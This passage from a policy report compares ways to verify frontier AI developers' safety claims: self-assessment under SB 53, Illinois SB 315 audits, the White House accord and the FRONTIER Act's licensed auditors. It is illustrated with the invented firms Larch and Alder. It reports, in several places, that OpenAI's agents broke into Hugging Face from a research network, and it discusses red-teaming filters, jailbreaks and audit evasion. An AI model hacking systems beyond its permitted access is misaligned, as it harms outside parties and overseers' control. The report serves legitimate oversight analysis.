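*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, defends SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma. If legislators act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own risk management while evidence is collected for later laws. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

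Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and say that California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure that government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. The first two concern the "verify" half of the slogan. They write that the approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims, but the act itself relies mostly on companies' own reports, tips from employees and lawsuits. The incident rules are also narrow. They did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, and they cover loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury.

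Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, warns in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without strong third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group quotes the California report's statement that "transparency alone is insufficient". The state therefore adopted the report's call for disclosure more fully than its call for independent verification.

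### Testers the developer invites

Self-assessment often includes outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process in which internal teams first test whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability. If it has, they apply safeguards, test them and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders can help at either stage, and the Forum distinguishes three purposes for outside help.

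- **Confirmation** means checking the developer's own work. An assessor might rerun a test, or ask whether a biology quiz measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge.
- **Robustness** means testing the same claim by different methods, which the assessor chooses. Red-teaming a filter belongs here.
- **Supplementation** means adding skills or staff that the developer lacks, such as a virologist who helps to design a test.

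OpenAI's account of its external testing describes three forms. For GPT-5, outside organisations ran their own evaluations, and those working on biology and cybersecurity tried the model with and without safeguards. For gpt-oss, outsiders reviewed OpenAI's method, and the company published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biologists tried their own scenarios on a version that refused nothing and scored how much it would help a novice. The gpt-oss review changed the final experiment, so invited outsiders can improve a developer's work.

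The developer still controls the scope and timing. The Forum says that developers bring in assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and the developer judges which those are. OpenAI offers all its assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy.

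OpenAI has published contract excerpts that show how far this control can reach. In one, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the assessor's own findings from them and the terms of the agreement, and the assessor needs written approval before publishing. In another, most confidentiality obligations end after two years, but by then a frontier model is out of date. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI's review, so OpenAI does not suppress all outside work, but readers cannot tell from these reports whether others went unpublished.

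In September 2026, the heads of several leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether they work, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord goes further than pure self-assessment because an outsider examines the controls, though these are still the company's own. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was among the experts who doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust.

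### Conflicts of interest

Waiting for outside auditors causes delay, but the wish to avoid delay also gives a developer's own testers a reason to stop early, which makes their assessments harder to trust. The Decoder mentioned reports in 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. A review may be shorter because it is more efficient or because it is less thorough, and outsiders have little means of telling which.

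Defenders of self-assessment can point to times when developers acted against their commercial interest. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own framework. It had also paused parts of its training for two weeks and kept some of its largest runs on hold while it added safeguards. Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen report. No regulator had ordered these decisions. But OpenAI made its changes partly in response to the Hugging Face break-in, when it was under intense scrutiny. Outsiders also see only the times a company stopped, and cannot count the times its results gave it reason to stop and it went ahead.

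### Commitments a company can rewrite

xAI's removal of its numerical limit was a small change beside the one Anthropic made in February 2026, with the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the framework it first published in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, lists what the company gave up in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. It abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if doing so would be dangerous.

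Anthropic's main reason, in Mowshowitz's account, was that stopping while less careful rivals went on would not make the world safer. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that two years of experience had shown the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits, and that the new version would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that defends the change, argues more generally that because AI changes so fast, a rigid promise can commit a company to things that turn out not to help safety. The post says it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, but not hard to change policies in general.

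The Centre for the Governance of AI accepts part of the case for self-assessment with disclosure. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, its researchers prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep. They welcome the new risk reports but note that these still rely largely on self-reporting, and they worry that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of the policy by July 2026.

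OpenAI had prepared for the same pressure in April 2025, when it revised its framework to let it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). According to The Decoder, overall risk must not rise as a result, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. In August 2026 the company began rewriting the framework again. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) explains that models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. Internal standards can evidently go out of date too, though a company can replace them faster than a legislature can replace legal ones.

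SB 53 allows such changes. A large developer that materially modifies its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but nobody has to approve either. OpenAI has also written a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to cover the Californian and European rules, while its older framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. It is unclear whether California could enforce those additional promises. The older framework may fit SB 53's broad definition of a frontier AI framework, and the law's ban on misleading statements covers what a company says about its risk management in any document.

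Anthropic's reasons may be sound, but they show a limit of disclosure. If competition makes a promise too hard for one company to keep, disclosure lets everyone see that the promise is gone but does not restore it. Anthropic now holds that self-assessment is not enough, and Amodei argues that only a legal mandate can ensure that every developer complies.

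## The case for checking developers against their own rules

In a compliance audit, a developer writes its own rules and someone else judges whether it followed them. Supporters can present this as the quickest improvement on self-assessment, because an auditor could start with existing rules instead of waiting for a committee to write a standard. Many developers have already published their rules in a framework, and California, New York and Illinois now require large developers to have one.

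### Why start with the company's own promises

Experts disagree about how many hours of red-teaming a biology filter should withstand. The 40 hours in Larch's specification depended on guesses about how long a novice would persist. But if Larch promises 40 hours in its own framework, an auditor only has to check whether the testers worked them. Likewise, an auditor can establish that Larch took 60 hours to review an alert without deciding whether 24 hours is the right limit.

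A legislature can require audits of developers against their own rules before the science is settled. Companies with different models can use different safeguards, and can adopt a better method without asking a regulator to amend a rule. Singer and colleagues praised this flexibility in California's SB 53, and compliance audits preserve it.

An audit also fills a gap in SB 53, which penalizes developers for breaking their promises but relies largely on employees to report them. Suppose employees report one breach in twenty. A $1 million fine then costs the company an average of $50,000 per breach, which may be less than the cost of preventing it. If an auditor finds four breaches in five, the average rises to $800,000. These detection rates are invented, but they show how an audit can make breaking a promise more expensive without a larger fine.

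Some of the evidence an auditor would need exists only inside the company. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. The newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. An auditor with access to those emails at the time could have compared the security checks OpenAI ran with the ones it had promised. This would have helped only if OpenAI had promised checks for the network where it tested unreleased models.

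The Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI legislation, compares AI auditors to accounting firms in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. It points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on the accounts they approve, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after signing off on Enron's books. The comparison fits the auditor's method, since both kinds of auditor check a company's records against written rules, but it fits the rules themselves less well. American public companies have to follow accounting standards that they did not write, so investors can compare one company's profit with another's. A developer audited against its own framework is more like a company that invents its own definition of profit and hires an accountant to confirm that it used the definition consistently.

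### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the act closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the Californian and New York laws, and the audit is its most notable addition. The FRONTIER Act would introduce a compliance audit at the federal level.

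The Illinois audit applies to large frontier developers, which must have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, almost eighteen months after the governor signed the act.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that each developer must retain an independent third party to audit its "compliance" every year. That could mean compliance with the act or with the company's framework, but for safeguards the difference is small. According to the bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a large developer must create, publish and implement a framework, and update it every year. So an auditor checking whether Larch has obeyed the act would have to read Larch's framework and find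 out whether Larch did what it promised.

The framework must address certain subjects:

- how the company assesses catastrophic risks and reduces them
- its cybersecurity and internal governance
- its use of third-party evaluations
- the risks from its own internal use of its models

Under the Californian model that Illinois follows, the state chooses the subjects, and the company chooses the thresholds and the safeguards. An auditor therefore checks a biology filter against whatever the developer has written about biology filters.

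Illinois did write some firm rules of its own. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. An auditor checking compliance with the Illinois act could fail a company that took five days, whatever its framework promised. However, this duty applies after a safeguard has failed and does not make the safeguard stronger.

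The act also sets requirements for access and for the reporting, retention and publication of audit results. This improves on private contracts, under which a developer can often decide how much of an assessment the public sees. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the law as part of a broader shift from self-reporting to independent verification. That description is fair as long as "verification" means checking that a company kept its promises, however weak those promises are.

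An annual audit also has to deal with frameworks that change during the year, as Anthropic's did in 2026. If an auditor applied only the latest version, a company that had broken a promise could delete it shortly before the audit. The auditor would have to compare each decision with the version in force when the company made it.

Illinois's penalties for repeat offenders are higher than California's. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It names the Attorney General as the only enforcer, so members of the public cannot sue under the act. For a company with revenue of $500 million, $3 million is 0.6% of annual revenue, and for the largest developers the share is far smaller. A published finding that they broke a safety promise may deter them more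 than the fine.

### The White House accord

The voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is only two pages long, including a page of signatures. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. The company puts in place internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It should also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
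2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord included no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed on some with the government's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates from the White House statement.

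| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards. Hiring early can help the auditor plan the work, but it also lets the company write its standards knowing who will apply them and what that auditor is likely to examine. The board committee must meet by the same deadline as the standards, so it may have no audit results to consider at its first review.

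The accord contains one demanding requirement, that models should not hack or access systems in unintended ways. OpenAI's agents did that when they broke into Hugging Face. But the accord does not specify how an auditor should test for such behaviour or how much risk is acceptable. The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can answer those questions for itself. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. If they succeed, an auditor might be able to apply the same standard to all six companies, though the companies would still have written it.

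The scope of the audit is unclear too. Under the September text, the auditor would assess the controls, whereas the December statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes an internal team and an external auditor "to monitor model safety". These are different jobs, since an auditor of controls might confirm that Larch's staff review alerts on time, while someone monitoring the model might attack it every week. Neither description makes clear whether the auditor would test misuse safeguards such as Larch's filter. The accord's controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends, and a filter could fail without either changing.

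Stan points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, and a company that hired no auditor by 31 December would face embarrassment but no penalty under the accord. Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. According to the Associated Press, President Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start, and its text states that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

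Even a company willing to be audited has to find a competent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord has a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation. The question is still reasonable, because companies have less than a month to hire an auditor for work that has no accepted standard.

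### How a vague framework can pass

The weakness of a compliance audit is easiest to see by comparing two companies. Suppose Larch has a competitor, Alder, also invented, with a similar model but a much vaguer framework. The same auditor visits both and has full access to their records.

| | Larch | Alder |
|---|---|---|
| Promise about serious alerts | Staff will review every alert within 24 hours | Staff will review alerts "in a timely manner" |
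| What the auditor finds | Staff reviewed 197 of 200 within 24 hours; the slowest took 60 hours | Staff reviewed 40 of 200 within 24 hours; the slowest took nine days |
| Promise about red-teaming | Six outside experts will work forty hours each before a release | The company will carry out "appropriate" testing |
| What the auditor finds | Six experts worked forty hours each | Two employees spent an afternoon on it |
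| Verdict | Fail | Pass |

Larch is the safer company, but it fails because of three late alerts. If the Illinois Attorney General treated each as a separate violation, Larch could owe up to $7 million. Alder would owe nothing. Alder's framework gives no number for "timely", so an auditor who insisted that nine days is not timely would have to bring in a standard from elsewhere, which would turn part of the compliance audit into an adequacy assessment.

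Larch's lawyers would now have a good reason to replace "within 24 hours" with "promptly". California would let Larch do this if it published the change and a justification within 30 days. Better auditing strengthens that reason, because the expected cost of $800,000 per breach applies only to promises precise enough for a breach to be clear. Companies already have other reasons to loosen their frameworks, as the changes at Anthropic and xAI show, and audits could add one more.

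Supporters of compliance audits reasonably reply that a published audit would expose how weak Alder's promise is. Alder publicly promises "timely" reviews, but only an auditor can reveal that they have taken up to nine days. Customers and legislators could then see that Larch fell short of a strict standard while Alder met a lax one. Alder might tighten its practices to avoid the comparison, and Larch would have less reason to weaken its promises.

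This works only if the report includes the auditor's findings as well as the verdict. A list of companies marked "pass" or "fail" would make Alder look better than Larch. The auditor should also be free to say that a promise is too vague to test. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into checkable controls first. The auditor could then list any promise that can't be turned into a control as "not assessable", and Alder would get many of those entries instead of a pass.

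Readers also need comparable figures. If Alder counts an alert as serious only when someone asks for a complete weapon design, it may have five serious alerts a year and review them all within an hour. Larch's 200 alerts would look worse only because it used a broader definition. A shared definition of "serious alert" would solve this, but somebody other than Alder would have to write it. The reply therefore depends on a little outside standard-setting, even if each company can still choose its own limits.

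Exposure must also have consequences for the company. A shop that uses Alder's model to answer customers' emails bears little of the risk that a stranger will use it to make a pathogen, so it may buy the cheaper model anyway. Critics have attacked weak frameworks before, with mixed results. AI Lab Watch objected to xAI's ambiguous limit, and a later version of the framework had no limit. Legislators, insurers and large government customers have more power to respond if they read the reports.

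The reply has a reasonable chance of being right in Illinois because of the state's publication rules, if the published results are detailed enough to show how each company performed. But under the White House accord, the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. Alder's directors would learn about the nine-day delay, while its customers and the legislators who might want a stricter rule would see only that Alder had hired an auditor.

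## The case for licensed auditors and a public standard

An auditor could fail Alder for taking nine days to review a serious alert if somebody outside the company had defined how long a "timely" review may take. Supporters of licensing want a public body to set such standards and licensed private auditors, the IVOs, to apply them. Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on the idea for two years, writes in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be "three separate entities".

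### Why the auditors should be private, and why they need a licence

The argument for private auditors is mostly about speed and skill. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that direct regulation is too static for such a fast-changing technology, and that lawmakers without technical training would write clumsy rules. A private firm can raise a salary to hire a filter specialist, or change its tests the week a new kind of jailbreak appears, while a ministry has civil-service pay scales and has to consult before it changes a binding rule. Brundage and colleagues also want to avoid relying entirely on governments for expertise and agility. They expect law firms, accountants, security testers and specialist non-profits to combine their skills through subcontracting.

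Private auditors also compete for clients, and they may attract more of them by testing less thoroughly. Suppose an expert finds a universal jailbreak in Larch's filter about once every 80 hours of work. One auditor's red team works for 240 hours and a rival's works for 24. If discoveries come at a steady rate, the first team has about a 5% chance of finding nothing (e⁻³) and the second has about a 74% chance (e⁻⁰·³). Larch would save money and probably pass by hiring the second, and the more thorough auditor would have to shorten its test or lose business.

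A public standard could set a minimum of 240 hours for every audit. Licensing would let government remove an auditor that promised 240 hours but worked only 24. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the firms that audit American listed companies. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and government would have the final say over its standards.

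Anthropic took a similar position in its June 2026 policy framework. In Fathom's account, the company wants licensed evaluators, pooled funding to build up the profession, and protections against developers shopping for a lenient evaluator. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would set the safety outcomes. OpenAI's proposal from about the same time would let each developer hire its own auditor and have CAISI set only the audit method. A rule about method alone might require an auditor to attack Larch's filter for 240 hours and report a jailbreak found in the thirty-first hour, without settling whether that jailbreak counts as a failure.

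Fathom concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary verification better than the compulsory verification it wants for catastrophic risks. It does not explain why, but the incentives differ. A company that volunteers is paying for a seal that customers trust, so a lenient auditor's seal is worth little to it, while a company that must be verified may only want to pass. The case for licensing auditors, and for a standard they cannot weaken, is therefore strongest when audits are compulsory.

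### How much an auditor can establish

A licence can show that an auditor is competent and independent, but not how deeply it examined a particular company. The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are meant to show that. The dates in the last column are their January 2026 estimates, and all except the first depended on investment.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What it can miss | Feasible |
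|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of one system, with filters on or off; some internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Now |
| AAL-2 | Months at least; partial access to the system's internals; training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | Negligence; cherry-picked results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
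| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large secret training runs | Tampering with the monitoring tools or hardware; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

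An AAL-1 auditor could find the jailbreak in Larch's filter, but would largely take Larch's word that staff review alerts on time. At AAL-2, the auditor would read the alert log, interview the night-shift staff and confirm that the tested model is the one customers use. That would probably uncover the 60-hour delay. If Larch had quietly given one large customer a version without the filter, an AAL-2 auditor might never find out, but an AAL-3 auditor should. AAL-4 is for a company that would exploit any chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might one day help the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

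They suggest AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. "With very high uncertainty", they estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two higher levels several million dollars a year. The independence rules also get stricter, from requiring auditors to disclose conflicts of interest at AAL-1 to requiring that someone other than the audited company pay for the audit at AAL-3.

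### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed attempt to write licensing into American law began as part of a larger bill, the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft on 4 June 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, CAISI would have licensed the IVOs. Every frontier developer with revenue above $500 million would have had to hire one to check that it followed its own framework and to judge whether the framework was good enough. The draft would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the usual federal scale, so its sponsors evidently thought a government body could overcome some of its hiring difficulties.

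On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Baeza Garcia (2026) describes in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* as a stand-alone bill drawn from the June draft. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) separates the two jobs that the draft had given to one auditor and assigns them to developers of different sizes.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
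|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a framework; have an independent auditor check compliance every year |
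| Very large frontier developer | Over the past 36 months, also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Retain a licensed IVO to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Each group also has the duties of the groups above it in the table. The revenue and spending figures include affiliates, so a company could not avoid these duties by putting its research in a subsidiary.

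The annual compliance audit resembles the Illinois one. The auditor needs relevant experience but no licence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its own framework, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks. The Under Secretary could use that power to stop Alder from promising "timely" reviews without a numerical deadline, or might only list the topics a framework must cover.

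The IVO's assessment goes much further. The developer would have to give the IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO's report would have to describe any significant limits on that access. The assessment would also cover models that the developer uses only internally, so OpenAI's research network, from which agents broke into Hugging Face, would have fallen within its scope.

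On paper, this access comes close to AAL-3, but the payment arrangements do not, because the developer chooses and hires its own IVO and the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. The government would also have to wait for the IVOs. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO. Even if the first licence were issued on the same day as the rules, the duty to hire one might not begin until eighteen months after the act became law.

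### What "acceptable" means

The IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Under the bill, mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how likely and how large each is. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does.

The definition of acceptable mitigation compares a model's risk with its usefulness and sets no ceiling on the risk. Suppose one model brings benefits worth $20 billion a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. If the IVO compares averages, the expected harm is $10 billion a year and the model passes. A second model has only a 0.2% chance each year of causing the same disaster, but its benefits are worth $1 billion a year. Its expected harm is $2 billion a year, so it fails, although it is five times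 less likely to cause a disaster. An economist might defend both verdicts, but they mean that a developer can justify weaker safeguards by making its model more useful.

The definition also gives the IVO the job of forecasting a model's benefits, and safeguard testing is poor preparation for that. A biologist who knows how to attack a filter has no special ability to predict what a model will do for medicine or productivity. The developer has such forecasts but also has a strong incentive to make them optimistic.

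The definition also doesn't specify how many hours a filter must withstand attack. The method Clymer and colleagues propose could connect the definition to a number of hours by estimating how much harm would be prevented by each extra day it takes to evade the filter. Someone would still have to choose the estimates, the tests and the pass mark.

### How the auditor comes to write part of the standard

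Under the House of Representatives bill, the IVO does much of that work. A licence applicant submits a plan setting out the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it would use. The plan must also explain how the applicant would prescribe remedies, keep its methods up to date and use subcontractors. The Under Secretary, who may consult expert panels, grants the licence after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

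Applied to a filter like Larch's, the standard would have several authors:

| Who decides | What they write | What it might say about Larch's filter |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | The definition of "acceptable" | The model's benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| The Under Secretary | Minimum requirements for frameworks and assessments | An assessment must include red-teaming by outside experts |
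| The IVO | Its own benchmarks and methods, subject to approval | Six experts must fail to find a universal jailbreak in forty hours each |

The entries in the last column are invented, but the bill would allow that division of labour. The IVO's benchmarks would still be an outside specification, though the IVO would be auditing companies against benchmarks it had designed itself.

Fathom presents this as an advantage. In its model, government sets the outcomes and the IVOs develop the technical criteria, because they can revise a test faster than a department can revise a rule. However, two licensed IVOs could have plans that differ in strictness. If one promised 240 hours of red-teaming and another promised 80, the Under Secretary might find both adequate, and Larch could choose the second. The filter with one discoverable jailbreak per 80 hours would then have about a 37% chance of passing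 instead of 5%. The Under Secretary could prevent this by setting detailed minimum requirements for assessments, but the more detailed they became, the less the IVOs could adapt, and the ability to adapt was a main reason for using private auditors.

The rules on losing a licence push the other way. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if:

- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work
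- a change compromised its independence from the AI industry
- its methods had become obsolete
- it broke its other duties under the act
- models it had verified did not achieve acceptable mitigation

An IVO could escape the last of these if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO that suspects a problem therefore protects its licence by reporting it, which may offset some of the pressure to please the company that hired it. But a failure may come to light only after a disaster, and if only two or three IVOs held licences, an Under Secretary would hesitate to close one. The bill asks the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of IVOs and their independence.

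### What happens after a failed assessment

The IVO would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes before the government saw the findings. If Larch were a very large developer and its filter failed, the timetable would run like this:

| Days after Larch receives the report | What has to happen |
|---|---|
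| 14 | Larch tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations |
| Up to 7 more | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 30 | Larch sends the findings and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |

If the IVO decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to say so in a new report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident.

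The bill sets a penalty of up to $1 million a day for failing to retain an IVO, refusing access, missing a report or misrepresenting what the company has done. A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty under the rules on compliance. The bill does not directly punish inadequate safeguards, so Larch could pay more for reviewing an alert late, in breach of its own promise, than for selling a model whose filter an expert can defeat in 31 hours. The Under Secretary may write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but the penalty clause does not list a breach of those rules.

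Because the penalty is daily, a violation that lasted a year could still cost $365 million, or about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its August rate. Publication may hurt the company more than the penalty, because the bill leaves generally applicable law in place, and someone injured with Larch's help could show a court that an expert had warned the company.

If the IVO decides that the failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of the model. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in court. Disobeying an order could cost up to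 $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present even if the disaster is years away, so a broad reading would cover almost any serious weakness in a biology filter, while a narrow one would cover only an attack already in preparation. The IVO is required only to refer the matter, and the Secretary may decline to act.

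Other proposals attach different consequences to a failed audit. The June draft relied on attorneys general to seek an injunction. Fathom reports that Anthropic would let government block or deter a model's release if an outside assessor finds its risk unacceptable, while OpenAI's blueprint would give government only an advisory role. Under Fathom's voluntary scheme, a company would lose its certificate and any legal protection that came with it.

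### Objections to the federal bill

The most contentious part of the June draft would have overridden, for three years, state and local laws aimed at AI model development. House Democrats, labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The bill's sponsors answer that one set of national rules is better than a patchwork. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as promising developers "clear rules of the road".

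The FRONTIER Act's restriction is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass laws about children's use of AI, the companies that deploy it and their own AI purchases. But the restriction has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as examples of what the restriction targets. The restriction appears to take effect as soon as the act does, although the federal duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit begin a year later. During that year, developers might have neither a state nor a federal duty to be audited. Adding a sentence that delays the restriction would solve this problem.

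Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill's emergency orders partly address this complaint, but they would also be the only way any federal official, including the President, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

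In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight will begin too late without records made at the time and "truly independent verification". The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep each assessment and its supporting material for at least five years, but it does not expressly require engineers to record their safety decisions as they make them. An IVO that arrived at OpenAI in August would have had to use whatever evidence survived to work out why on-call staff let a test continue in June.

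The bill also protects IVOs from being sued over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is reasonable, because few firms would take on the work if one missed jailbreak could bankrupt them. Brundage and colleagues support legal protection only for auditors who follow established best practice. Under the bill, a careless IVO would keep its immunity and would mainly risk losing its licence.

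Sacks's complaint about the burden on small companies is weaker against this bill. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, says that it concentrates on a "handful of companies", and the thresholds support his claim. The Under Secretary could raise them as computing gets cheaper but could not lower them, so a small company that found a cheap way to train a dangerous model would stay outside the law. OpenAI has accepted the central requirement. In September, CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that the company supported parts of the bill, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment.

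Support has not yet led to a vote. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the House and Senate do not pass the FRONTIER Act before a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Licensing in California and Virginia

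Several states have started to build parts of the system. The Transparency Coalition listed measures from California and Virginia among the laws enacted by October 2026, but none yet contains a standard for safeguards.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who writes the standard | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Working groups convened by the state's Government Operations Agency | IVOs, for developers that volunteer |
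| California AB 1405 | Enacted | No safeguard standard; the law governs who may carry out AI audits | Auditors on a state register |
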